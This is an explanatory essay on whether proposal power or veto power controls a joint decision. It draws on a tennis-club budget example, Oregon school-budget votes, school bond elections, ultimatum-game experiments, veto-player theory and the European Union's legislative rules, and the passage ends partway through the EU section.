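# Proposing versus blocking: agenda-setting power and veto power as tests of who controls a joint decision

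## Two roles in a joint decision

In many joint decisions, one party makes a proposal and another must approve it before it takes effect. For example, the treasurer of a tennis club drafts the yearly budget, but it takes effect only if the chair signs it. People can reasonably disagree about which of the two controls the club's money.

One view, the proposal test, is that whoever chooses what goes forward has control. The treasurer picked one budget out of the many he could have written, and the chair saw only that one. The rival view, the veto test, is that whoever can refuse has control, since the treasurer has to write a budget that the chair will sign. Both views are right about the club as far as they go, and choosing between them requires more facts, above all what happens to the money if the chair says no.

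Such pairs are common in politics. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004), a review of the formal work, finds the same arrangement where a legislature sends a bill to a president, a government submits a finished treaty to parliament, a board puts a budget to the voters, or an official offers a superior an alternative to current policy.

### The terms, on a line from 0 to 100

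Suppose the only open point in the budget is what percentage of the club's surplus goes to the tennis courts, with the rest going into savings. A party's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best. The treasurer's is 80 percent and the chair's is 50 percent, and each likes an outcome less the farther it is from that point in either direction.

The treasurer is the *proposer*, the party that decides what goes forward for approval. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) call this party the agenda setter in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, the paper on which most later models build. The chair is the *vetoer*, who can block the budget because it needs her approval. In *Veto Players*, a comparative study of political institutions, Tsebelis (2002) uses "veto player" more broadly, for any individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change policy. By that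 definition, the agenda setter is also a veto player, the one who makes the offer to the others.

The *default* is what happens if the vetoer refuses. In the club it might be last year's share, or a freeze on all spending. Most writers call it the "status quo", though Tsebelis acknowledges that "default" would be more exact, since a rule or a vote may set a different fallback. Romer and Rosenthal give two examples, last year's spending and no spending at all, and assume that the law fixes the default and the setter cannot change it.

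The *acceptance set* (the literature's "winset") contains every outcome that the vetoer likes at least as well as the default. If the default is 40, refusing leaves the chair 10 points from her ideal of 50, so she will sign anything from 40 to 60. If the default is 10, she will sign anything from 10 to 90. Cameron and McCarty give the general rule that, with the default at *q* and the vetoer's ideal point at *p*, the set runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q*, the point equally far from *p* on the other side. If the default is 50, the chair's set contains only 50, and the treasurer's power to propose is of no use to him. Tsebelis likewise concludes that in whole political systems, it makes no difference who controls the agenda when no change can pass.

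A *take-it-or-leave-it offer* is a proposal that the vetoer can accept or refuse but cannot change. When the default is 40, the treasurer's best such offer is 60, the point in the acceptance set nearest to his preferred 80. The chair is as well off at 60 as at 40, and modelers usually assume that she then accepts.

An *amendment right* is the power to change a proposal before the decision. With this right, the chair could change 60 to 50 and sign. *Gatekeeping* is the power to stop a matter from coming up for decision. Suppose last year's share was 60 and carries over unless a new budget changes it. The chair would sign anything from 40 to 60, but nothing in that range is better for the treasurer than 60, so he leaves the item out. The chair would prefer 50, but she has no proposal to sign or refuse.

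### Dividing and choosing

Tsebelis traces doubts about the value of a bare veto to Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, a history of Rome written more than two thousand years ago. In it, the tribunes of the plebs, who could block public acts on behalf of the common people, complain that they have become objects of contempt. The other party holds the executive power, while they have "only the right of protesting by their veto". Meanwhile, the patricians keep seizing land and lending at ruinous interest. As a remedy, the tribunes ask that a plebeian hold one of the two offices of consul.

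Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), had more faith in the separation of roles and built a constitution on it. In his model, one girl divides a cake and another chooses a piece. The first girl cuts evenly because her friend would otherwise take the larger piece. Harrington thought the whole mystery of a commonwealth lay in dividing and choosing. Among any twenty people, he reckoned, about six will be wiser than the rest, and these should form a senate that debates and proposes. The other fourteen should decide. In a nation too large to assemble, a representative body that shares the interest of the whole people decides instead.

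Harrington wanted the few to propose and the people to decide, so that the commonwealth could use the wisdom of the few without giving them control. The few could not also decide, since "the interest of the few is not the profit of mankind". If a single council had both powers, its members would only fight among themselves over the benefits. Harrington even wanted the people to decide in silence. On his account, Sparta lasted because its assembly resolved and never debated, while Athens came to ruin because its assembly both debated and resolved.

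The cake is a poor guide to that constitution, however, because the girl who chooses may take either piece, leaving the cutter with the smaller one if the cut is uneven. An assembly that can only vote yes or no gets the default if it refuses a proposal. If the second girl could only accept the slice she was offered or let the whole cake go to waste, the first could have offered her a thin one.

In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752), Hume called *Oceana* the only valuable model of a commonwealth yet published, but attacked its rule that the senate proposes laws and the people vote on them. Since the people vote only on what the senate sends them, the senate has a veto that "goes before the votes of the people". An assembly barred from debate can only resolve, "and then the senate carves for them". Hume concluded that the senate in effect holds all of Oceana's legislative power. His own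 scheme keeps the people's power to refuse laws and widens the right to propose them. A law that the senate has rejected still goes to the counties if ten of the hundred senators insist, and any five counties together can force a vote on a law of their own.

A modern theorem gives this suspicion of proposers some support. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature that votes by majority over a limited number of rounds. In each round, a single agenda setter may propose a replacement for the policy left in place by the last vote. Members vote with the final result in mind, and the setter cannot commit in advance to later proposals. Suppose that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that she and a majority both strictly prefer. Then, given enough rounds, she obtains her favourite policy in every equilibrium,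 wherever the legislature began. Different majorities can approve different steps, so no one group of members has to approve them all.

Ali and colleagues extend the result to every voting rule under which no individual holds a veto, provided the setter can include money in her proposals. The tennis club has a veto holder, so the extension doesn't cover it. At a share of 60, the treasurer wants a higher share and the chair wants a lower one, so no change pleases both, and further rounds of proposals would not get the treasurer to 80. The theorem is good evidence for the proposal test in large assemblies, but it is much less useful when one person's signature is indispensable.

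### Enacting and preventing

The classic defence of that signature comes from Montesquieu, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguishes two powers that a part of government may hold over legislation. The power of resolving is the right to ordain something by one's own authority, or to amend what others have ordained. The power of rejecting is the right to annul someone else's resolution, and his example is the Roman tribunes. The right to amend therefore belongs to the power of resolving, so a chair who may rewrite the budget has more than a veto.

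Montesquieu adds that someone who holds the power of rejecting may also give approval, but this approval "passes for no more than a declaration" that he does not intend to reject. It derives entirely from his right to refuse and does not make him an author of the decision.

Montesquieu divided the powers to protect political liberty, by which he meant the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe. He argued that anyone with power will push it as far as it goes, so power has to check power. He wanted the king to have the power of rejecting because without it the legislature would soon strip the executive of its prerogatives. But he thought liberty would be lost if the king also had the power of resolving. He gave the nobles their own chamber because most resolutions in a common assembly would go against them. Since a hereditary body may be tempted to serve its own interests, he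 left the nobles only the power to reject where there was most to gain from corruption, as in tax laws.

Montesquieu also argues that the king does not need to propose anything, because he can reject any resulting measure he dislikes. This is sound for Montesquieu's purpose, which is to let the king keep a prerogative he already has. A veto guarantees its holder only the default, and that is all such a king needs. Livy's tribunes held the same power, but their people already suffered from debt and lost land, and blocking new measures could not remedy either. Hume made the general point when he wrote that exorbitant power comes less from new laws than from a failure to remedy old abuses.

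Skjönsberg and Waldmann (2025), in *Reconstructing Oceana*, read Hume's essay on the perfect commonwealth as a reply to Montesquieu as well as to Harrington. Hume clearly differs from Montesquieu on the royal veto. He thought it mattered little because it came last, and few princes would dare to reject a popular bill once both houses had debated it and agreed on it. But he thought a king who could keep bills out of parliament in the first place would be an absolute monarch.

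### What an accepted proposal leaves open

That judgment rests on how seldom a king would refuse, but a rarely used veto can still be strong. In Cameron and McCarty's basic model, each side knows the other's preferences, so the proposer never sends anything the vetoer would reject. No vetoes occur, but the vetoer's preferences shape what the proposer sends. When the default in the club is 40, the treasurer proposes 60 although he wants 80. Someone who counted refusals would find none and would miss this concession of 20 points. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power can't be inferred from how often vetoes occur.

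American presidents are the best-studied case. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2 percent of all enactments. Among very important enactments under divided party government, the rate was as high as 20 percent. Congress may also soften a bill in advance to avoid a veto, and a count of vetoes misses these cases. The overall extent of this softening is hard to establish because, as Cameron points out, there has never been a president without the veto to compare with. Hume's timid king would also have no vetoes to count, but for the opposite reason, since everyone knows he will not refuse a bill and so nobody drafts with him in mind.

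Acceptances are no easier to interpret. Suppose the club's minutes record only that the treasurer proposed 80 and the chair signed. Those minutes could describe two different cases. In the first, the chair's ideal point is 80 and she would have written the same budget herself. Cameron calls the veto irrelevant in the parallel case of a president who supports the bill. In the second, her ideal point is 50, as before, and a refusal would have cut the share to 10. Signing leaves her 30 points from what she wants and refusing would leave her 40, so she signs, and the treasurer gets everything he hoped for.

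Romer and Rosenthal modeled approvers who accept a proposal because the alternative is worse. Their voters face an official who wants the largest possible budget, and if they turn it down they may get no public service at all. "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat", they write, and the more the setter gains from making the proposal. To tell whether a chair approved a proposal because she liked it or because the default was worse, an observer would have to know the default and her own preferences, including what she would have written if she had drafted the proposal herself. Even then, how close the outcome came to her wishes would not show how much it would have changed if she had wanted something different.

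The same doubt arises when a person uses a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech, and an AI system drafts sentences for them to accept or refuse. Someone who accepts nearly every draft may do so because the drafts match exactly what they meant, or may be settling for something close because composing their own sentence is slow and exhausting. Which role does that person hold, and is it enough to make the words theirs?

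## One offer and the cost of refusing it

In the simplest version of the arrangement, the treasurer makes one offer, the chair signs or refuses it, and neither gets another turn. Each knows what the other wants and the default that takes effect if she refuses. If his ideal point stays at 80 percent and hers at 50, the outcome depends on the default, and the treasurer may get everything he wants or be unable to change anything.

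### Working back from the chair's answer

The chair answers last, so the treasurer has to work out her answer before he writes the budget. If the default is 30, she will accept any budget from 30 to 70, so he offers 70.

This offer leaves the chair no better off, because signing puts her 20 points above her ideal and refusing would have left her 20 points below it. The treasurer goes from 50 points away from his ideal to 10. Both would have preferred any share between 30 and 70 to the default, so both could have gained, but only the treasurer does. He can take the whole gain because the chair has to choose between 70 and 30, with no chance to pick 50 or 60.

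Other defaults give quite different results:

| Default | Shares the chair will sign | Outcome | Chair's distance from 50 if she refuses | Chair's distance from 50 at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 to 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

If the default is 10, the chair gains a little by signing, but only because the treasurer wants no more than 80. She would have signed anything up to 90, and a treasurer who wanted 90 would have asked for it, leaving her with no gain. If the default is 60, it stands, as in the earlier example of gatekeeping. If the default is 90, both want a smaller share, so the treasurer lowers it to 80, the share he prefers.

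Let *q* be the default, *p* the vetoer's ideal point and *s* the proposer's, with *s* above *p*. In general, if *q* is below *p*, the outcome is 2*p* − *q*, capped at *s*. If *q* is between *p* and *s*, the outcome is *q*. If *q* is above *s*, the outcome is *s*. For the club, the outcome is 80 if the default is at most 20, 100 minus the default if it is between 20 and 50, the default itself if it is between 50 and 80, and 80 if it is higher. If the proposer wants less than the vetoer, the mirror image of this rule applies.

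When the default is between 20 and 50, how much the treasurer wants makes no difference. If he wanted 100 percent for the courts, he would still offer 70 at a default of 30. At a default of 10, the chair would end up with 80 whether she wanted 48 or 55, so her exact wishes don't matter. She gets her favorite only when the default is exactly 50.

*Veto Games* (Miller 2000) applies the same model to a Congress that writes bills and a president who can veto them. The president's constitutional power is the same whatever the default is, but its effect on the law depends on how close the default is to what he wants. If the default is far from his ideal, he will sign almost anything, and even a veto that Congress cannot override has little or no effect on the law. If the default is close to his ideal, Congress can pass very little without his agreement, and whatever it does pass will also be close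 to his ideal.

Miller also considers a Congress that does not look ahead and passes the bill it likes best. In the club, a treasurer who did the same would propose 80 whatever the default. If the default were 30, the chair would refuse, and the share would stay at 30 although both wanted it higher. Looking ahead therefore helps the treasurer as well as the chair, or at least does her no harm.

The chair could do much better if she could bind herself in advance. Miller allows for this by adding a stage at the start, in which the president announces which bills he will sign and which he will veto. If the chair could commit to refusing everything except 50, the treasurer would propose 50, because it is 30 points from his ideal and the default of 30 is 50 points from it. But she has no reason to keep her word. If he proposes 65 anyway, signing leaves her 15 points from her ideal and refusing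 leaves her 20. In the basic model he knows this, so her announcement doesn't change what he proposes.

### How a bad default helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal had in mind budget-maximizing officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more of what they supply. The electorate, voting by majority rule, holds the veto. In the standard theory, if rival proposals could reach the ballot freely, spending would settle at the level preferred by the median voter, the one with as many voters wanting more as wanting less, whatever the default. With a single proposer, spending does depend on the default. As long as the default is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget and often increases it.

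Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters can approve the new bridge at the proposed cost or keep the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve. This is odd by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the best size for a new bridge shouldn't depend on how rickety the old one was, provided the new one is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so costly that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

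The bridge example also shows that "the vetoer" can be hard to identify in an electorate. Each club member dislikes a deviation from their preferred outcome equally in either direction, so a majority vote would follow the median member. Romer and Rosenthal allow voters to weigh costs differently, and in their three-voter example the deciding voter changes several times as the old bridge gets better.

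The chair can even gain when the treasurer is allowed to spend some money without approval. Suppose the club's default is 10, so that the treasurer gets his 80. The members then change the rules to let him spend 40 percent on the courts without asking anyone. The chair loses her veto over the first 40 points, but her default rises from 10 to 40, and the treasurer can now get no more than 60. She ends up 10 points from her ideal instead of 30. Romer and Rosenthal argue that a large majority of voters may likewise be better off if officials can levy some tax without a vote, because officials can no longer threaten them with no service at all.

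This made Romer and Rosenthal skeptical of a 1976 bill before Congress that would have required federal programs to come up for renewal at least every five years, with a review that started from zero. Its sponsors wanted to get rid of outdated programs. Romer and Rosenthal warned that when Congress was unwilling to abolish a program, a default of zero might strengthen the agency that wrote its budget, because the agency could ask for more when the alternative was no program at all. They thought this was particularly likely if overworked committees stopped looking closely. They preferred to restrain agencies with a default above zero, at least while agencies controlled the proposals.

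### Oregon's school budgets

Testing the model requires places that are alike except for their defaults, and defaults that the proposers didn't choose. Oregon more or less met both conditions because of a rule dating from 1916. Each school district could levy a certain amount every year without a vote, but needed voters' approval for anything more. As Romer and Rosenthal describe it, with some simplification, the amount allowed without a vote started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year, which multiplied it about 25 times by 1971. Superintendents in 1971 couldn't change that base. Those whose districts had spent freely in 1916 had a comfortable default, while many others had a default of zero or close to it.

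Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on budgets for the coming school year. In many Oregon districts the default budget was too low to keep the schools open. Failed votes had closed schools for several months in some of these districts, but very rarely, as one would expect if voters took the threat seriously.

Their statistical model predicts proposed spending per student from family income, the local cost of an extra dollar in taxes, the number of students per family and the default. It also estimates the default below which voters expect the schools to close. That level was about $211 per student, compared with an average first proposal of $957. Below it, a still lower default should give the superintendent no further advantage, since voters would expect the schools to close either way. The threat of closure raised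 proposals by an estimated 14.3 percent, based on a comparison of districts with defaults just below that level and just above it.

Above the closing level, the simple theory predicts that proposals fall as the default rises. In the estimates, however, a default 10 percent higher went with a proposal almost 2 percent higher. Ladha and colleagues point out that when turnout is uncertain, the theory no longer determines whether proposals rise or fall with the default. Another possibility is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 still cared more about schools in 1971, in ways that income and tax figures don't capture. Either way, the Oregon data give much stronger support to the idea that a disastrous default strengthens the proposer than to the exact slope of the formula.

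The state gave each district a grant, on average about $229 per student, even if voters rejected the district's budget. The grant was therefore part of the default, but voters seemed not to know about it. The voting and spending figures fit best if voters took account of only about 3 percent of the grant, and Ladha and colleagues could not rule out that voters ignored it entirely. A dollar of state aid led to a dollar of extra spending and no reduction in local taxes. On average, this raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent.

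Voters' ignorance also made them fear closure more than they should have. The average grant was larger than the $211 needed to keep schools open, so voters who understood the grant would have known that almost every district could keep its schools open after a refusal. Many voters did not understand it, and in a substantial number of districts the superintendent also gained the extra 14.3 percent.

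In the formula, the veto ensures that the chair never ends up worse off than the default, but only because she knows what the default is. Suppose it is really 40 and she believes it is 20. She will sign a budget of 80, which is 30 points from her ideal, although refusing would have left her only 10 points away. This can happen even if the treasurer never lies to her and just sees no reason to mention the real default.

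The vote results fit the view that officials ask for about as much as they can get. A superintendent who knew exactly what voters wanted would ask for the largest budget that half of them would accept, and every budget would pass narrowly. The typical first proposal in Oregon won about 53.5 percent of the vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 per student too much in an average district would have cut this to 44.6 percent, and the proposal would have failed.

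Many proposals lost. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. State law allowed up to eight attempts a year, so these were not quite take-it-or-leave-it offers. Voters could reject one budget and wait for another, though it would come from the same office. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had worked out that a superintendent with several attempts should start high and come down a little after each defeat.

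In practice the superintendents hardly lowered their requests. After losing the first vote, 16 of the 42 districts put the same amount on the ballot again and 3 asked for more. Of the 23 that cut their request, only 10 cut it by more than 2 percent. The average request fell from $985 per student to $973. Yet all 42 districts eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suspect that the electorate changed instead of the offer. Turnout tends to rise after a defeat, perhaps most among parents who fear a shutdown, and in some districts the number of No votes fell even as more people voted. Voters risked little by refusing the first offer, since another vote would follow, but refusing again as the school year approached meant risking closed schools.

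These comparisons are all between districts in a single year, and districts differ in many ways. Oregon later changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed every district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used this change to test the model again and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

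The safety net changed only what happened after voters rejected a budget. School districts could still propose and voters still could not amend, but the change was enough to weaken the districts. This is the best evidence from Oregon that their power had depended on the default, since the same districts faced the same kind of vote before and after. Voters still felt some pressure to approve, because last year's dollars buy less when prices rise. The safety net also made each year's approved budget the floor for the next year's, so a Yes vote now affected later years too.

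### Classrooms, plumbing and playing fields

In Oregon the proposal was a single number, but most proposals also have contents, which a voter who can only say yes or no must accept or reject together. For example, an American school district that wants to issue bonds to pay for buildings usually has to put the loan to a local vote, and property taxes repay it. In June 2022, the Fremont Union High School District in California asked for $275 million in a single question that covered science labs, arts facilities, ventilation and earthquake safety, among other things. Voters who wanted the earthquake safety but not the arts facilities could not vote for one without the other. The measure needed 55 percent of the vote and got 55.7 percent.

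This example comes from *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025), which uses data on 7,511 bond votes held in eight states between 1995 and 2017. The paper treats the district as the agenda setter. The district decides whether to propose a bond, and proposing one has a cost of its own. It then chooses the bond's size and contents, and voters approve or reject it. The states' approval requirements range from a simple majority to two thirds. About 73 percent of the bonds passed, and on average they received 8 percentage points more than they needed.

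A budget-maximizing district that knew exactly what voters would accept would have asked for more until that margin was gone, so the 8 points suggest that districts were unsure of the voters and asked for less to be safe. Even so, more than a quarter of the bonds failed. The default was also milder than in Oregon, where voters had faced closed schools. If a bond failed, the district still had its old buildings and could try again later, so the model treats a year without a bond as neutral for voters.

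To find out how far voters and districts disagree, Biasi and colleagues sorted each bond's stated purposes into basic infrastructure such as roofs and plumbing, extra capacity such as new classrooms, and upgrades such as athletic facilities and auditoriums. They inferred voters' preferences from how the Yes vote varied with a bond's size and contents, and districts' preferences from what they chose to propose, given the risk of losing. They conclude that the two sides' preferences only partly align, with voters leaning toward more classroom space and districts toward upgrades.

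The disagreement looks narrower in the detailed estimates than in this summary. On average, both sides rank basic infrastructure first. The clearest result is that voters dislike paying for upgrades. A bond that includes them gets about 2.6 percentage points fewer Yes votes, and the largest loan that the average voter would accept drops by about $8,800 per pupil. The effects of classrooms and basic repairs on the vote are too small to distinguish from zero. For districts, the estimated difference between upgrades and classrooms is about 1 percent of the district's payoff on average, though districts vary a good deal. Upgrades still appeared in 37 percent of the bonds, so districts often accepted a smaller Yes vote to include them.

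In 2000, California's voters weakened the veto by passing Proposition 39, which lowered the share of votes a school bond needed from two thirds to 55 percent. In theory, districts should then propose larger bonds, pass more of them, and choose contents closer to what they want, because they no longer have to win over their more reluctant voters. In the study's simulation that keeps the two-thirds rule, California invests substantially less in its schools, but the contents of the bonds change only slightly. Student achievement grows 19 percent less than it actually did, and house prices grow about as much. If these estimates are right, the tougher veto mostly made bonds smaller and rarer. It did little to shift spending from playing fields to classrooms, perhaps because a vote on the whole package is a poor way to object to one part of it.

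Their conclusion is open to some doubt. Milyo (2025), in *Comments on How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, notes that a district using the lower requirement also had to list its projects for the voters, submit to annual audits, set up a citizens' oversight board, keep the tax below a cap, and hold the vote at a regular election, when a different mix of people turns out. Any of these conditions could have changed what voters would accept. He adds that once a proposal varies in several respects, there may be no single voter whose approval decides the outcome.

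His more basic objection is that voters may pay little attention to what is in a bond. If they follow endorsements, or their general trust in local government, their votes don't reveal what they think of classrooms or auditoriums. *Bonds on the Ballot* (Pearson-Merkowitz, Dyck and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Only about half of the voters it surveyed could say how bonds are financed, and in an experiment in the same study, simple cues were enough to change people's preferences between borrowing and taxes. Oregon's voters had overlooked state aid half a century earlier, and these findings suggest that such gaps in knowledge were not unique to Oregon. This is awkward for the setter model, in which the vetoer compares the offer with the default, because many actual voters may not have a clear view of either.

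### Refusing at a loss

The analysis so far assumes that the vetoer accepts any offer at least as good as the default, but in laboratory experiments people often refuse such offers. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get the default, which is zero. A responder who cares only about money should accept a single cent, and a proposer who expects this should offer no more.

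Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first such experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7 percent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Many researchers repeated the experiment, and *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the money, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers, which left both players with nothing.

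Average offers varied widely among the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues review. In one, participants in Peru offered 26 percent on average, and in another, participants in Japan offered 51 percent. When researchers had responders state their lowest acceptable offer before seeing the proposer's choice, responders were less willing to accept an offer, and proposers offered more.

Proposers may offer so much because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. The dictator game tests this by removing the veto, so that the first player divides the money and the second receives what is left. If proposers cared only about fairness, they should give as much in this game as in the ultimatum game. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994) found that they gave significantly less. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, made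 the same comparison on a larger scale, with 96 results from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games. They found that the less developed a country's economy, the weaker the evidence that offers differ between the games. In richer countries, where most of the earlier experiments took place, the veto accounts for part of what responders receive.

The threat of refusal is credible because responders are willing to lose money to carry it out. Cochard and colleagues report that most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less, so even a proposer who cares only about money has to offer more than that if he wants to keep his own share. The chair of the tennis club could not credibly promise to refuse 65, because signing it was in her interest. A binding commitment would have made her threat credible, and so would a reputation for resenting sharp practice.

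The formula is especially vulnerable to this objection when the default is 30. The treasurer offers 70, and the model assumes that the chair signs even though she would be just as well off refusing. Since refusing would also leave him 40 points worse off, even a slight dislike of his behavior would be enough to make her refuse. A treasurer who expects this might offer 60, which would leave the chair 10 points and himself 30 points better off than if she refused. The formula is therefore best read as the most a proposer can get from a vetoer who cares only about the outcome, since a vetoer who also cares how the proposer has treated her can get more for herself.

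How much more a proposer can get depends on what the other person loses by refusing. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people refuse less often when the sum is larger, and in half of the experiments the players were dividing about 10 dollars or less. The players also know exactly how much the other player is keeping, which few voters in a budget referendum do. A student who turns down an offer to punish a greedy stranger may lose only two dollars, while an Oregon parent who voted against the budget to punish a greedy superintendent risked having the children at home until winter.

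## Several blockers, and a parliament that exchanged proposing for blocking

Suppose the tennis club changes its rules so that the budget also needs the signature of the secretary, who wants 40 percent of the surplus to go to the courts. The treasurer still wants 80, the chair still wants 50, and the default is 30. The secretary will sign only a budget that gives the courts 30 to 50 percent, and the chair would sign any of those too. The treasurer, who could get 70 when he had only the chair to satisfy, now proposes 50.

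The chair gets exactly what she wants, but not because of her veto. If the club abolished it, the secretary's veto would still hold the treasurer to 50. The outcome would also stay at 50 if the chair's ideal point were 45 or 60. Anyone who judged control by results would wrongly conclude that the chair runs the club's finances.

What a further signature does depends on who holds it:

| Vetoers' ideal points | Shares that all of them will sign | Outcome |
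|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 50 and 40 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 50, 40 and 45 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 50, 40 and 35 | 30 to 40 | 40 |
| 50, 40 and 20 | 30 only | 30 |

Adding a third vetoer who wants a share of 45 doesn't change the outcome. One who wants 35 brings the share down to 40, which is less than the chair wants. If the third vetoer wants 20, which is below the default, no change can pass.

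The treasurer's power to propose shrinks along with the range. If the chair is the only vetoer, replacing the treasurer with one who wants 20 moves the outcome from 70 to 30, because the new treasurer would leave the default in place. Once the secretary has a veto, the same replacement moves the outcome only from 50 to 30, and in the last row it doesn't change the outcome at all. Tsebelis states the general relation: the more "policy stability" a system has, meaning the impossibility of significant departures from the default, the less it matters who sets the agenda.

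However, extra vetoes do not always change the outcome. If the default were 90, everyone in the first two rows would want a lower share, and the treasurer would lower it to 80, his preferred share, with or without the secretary's veto.

### Who counts as a veto player

Tsebelis introduced this theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare kinds of political system that political scientists usually treat separately, such as presidential and parliamentary ones. The capacity for change falls as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united.

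To count the blockers, Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, begins with the bodies whose agreement the constitution requires. Greece has one, its parliament, and the United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. If a stable coalition controls a chamber, he counts the coalition's parties instead of the chamber, because each of them can stop a bill.

His example is a parliament of five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If any three parties can combine to pass a law, no single party holds a veto. If three of them form a lasting government, a proposal has to please all three, so far fewer proposals can pass. The parties' opinions and the default are the same in both cases.

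The last step is to remove the redundant vetoes. Tsebelis says that other players "absorb" a veto player whose position lies among theirs. The chair, at 50, is between two other veto players, the secretary at 40 and the treasurer at 80, so she will favor any change from the default that both of them want.

The same holds when several issues are at stake. If the default and a proposal are two points on a map, a line halfway between them, at right angles to the path joining them, separates the players who are closer to the proposal, and so prefer it, from the rest. If only one player dissents, all the others are on the proposal's side of the line, so the dissenter can't be standing among them. A player who does stand among the others therefore never blocks a proposal they all want.

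In France, the president has to sign government ordinances, but parliament can pass the same measures as ordinary laws without his consent. When he belongs to the parliamentary majority, the choice of route makes little difference. When a right-wing majority tried to legislate by ordinance under President Mitterrand, he refused to sign, and it had to take the bills through parliament instead. His signature had always been required, but it became an obstacle only when his views fell outside the range of views within the majority.

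The effect of internal unity is harder to see in the club example because every vetoer is one person. In a chamber that votes by majority, different majorities may favor different small changes, so some change can pass even where single individuals in the same positions would be deadlocked. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes later passed.

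These rules group Italy with the United States as countries with many veto players, and Britain with Greece as countries with one. Tsebelis does not say which is better, because people want the default to be hard to change only if they like it. He expects stability to have the side effect of giving judges and officials more room to decide what the law means, since elected politicians can't change it.

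### Majority rule with no vetoer

At the opposite extreme, nobody can block anything alone and one person chooses every proposal. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this person can lead the voters from any starting point to any other point through a series of proposals that each win a majority. His theorem assumes that voters decide by simple majority on at least two issues at once, that each voter prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal point, and that no option can beat every other. Charles Plott had shown in 1967 that, with several issues, such an option exists only under very restrictive conditions.

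For example, suppose a committee of three, Ana, Ben and Carla, votes on how many hundreds of dollars to spend on the courts and on the clubhouse. Ana's ideal is 40 for the courts and 40 for the clubhouse, Ben's is 60 and 40, and Carla's is 50 and 60. They start at 50 and 47, and an outsider makes three proposals.

| Courts and clubhouse | Ana's distance from her ideal | Ben's | Carla's | Votes in favor |
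|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 47 (start) | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | |
| 50 and 34 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 | Ana, Ben |
| 30 and 44 | 10.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 | Ana, Carla |
| 74 and 66 | 42.8 | 29.5 | 24.7 | Ben, Carla |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three members end up worse off than when they began. With a veto, Carla would have stopped the first proposal. A vetoer who compares each proposal with the policy in force can never end up farther from her ideal than she started, however many votes there are.

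The theorem assumes that the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences, faces no rival proposals, and has as many rounds as the route requires. It also assumes that members vote on each pair of options without considering later votes. Ana gained about 1.4 points in the first two votes and lost 32 in the third, and she would have voted differently if she had foreseen that loss. The theorem of Ali and colleagues does not require members to ignore later votes.

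A single vote can also move policy only a limited distance. Tsebelis uses a measure called the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters into two halves. One vote can increase the outcome's distance from the circle's center by at most twice the radius. Among Ana, Ben and Carla the radius is about 6, so each vote could add up to about 12 points. The circle generally shrinks as the number of voters with distinct positions grows, so leading a large assembly to an extreme may take many votes.

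### Europe's conditional agenda setter

The European Union has several times changed who proposes and who blocks laws while keeping the same institutions, which makes it a good place to compare the two powers. The Commission drafts laws. The Council, made up of national ministers, has to approve them. The Parliament, which citizens have elected directly since 1979, could do little more than give opinions until 1987.

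In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, Tsebelis and Garrett simplify the Council to seven governments, ordered from least to most by how much European integration they want. Suppose their ideal points are 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80.

For most of the period before 1987, the governments decided unanimously, so each held a veto. Any policy between 10 and 80 was then safe from change, because at least one government would object to moving it. The unanimity rule restrained the governments more than the Court of Justice, which could interpret a law anywhere in that range because the governments could not agree on how to correct it. A *qualified majority*, roughly five votes in seven, narrows the safe range to 40 to 60. With a simple majority, only 50 is safe.

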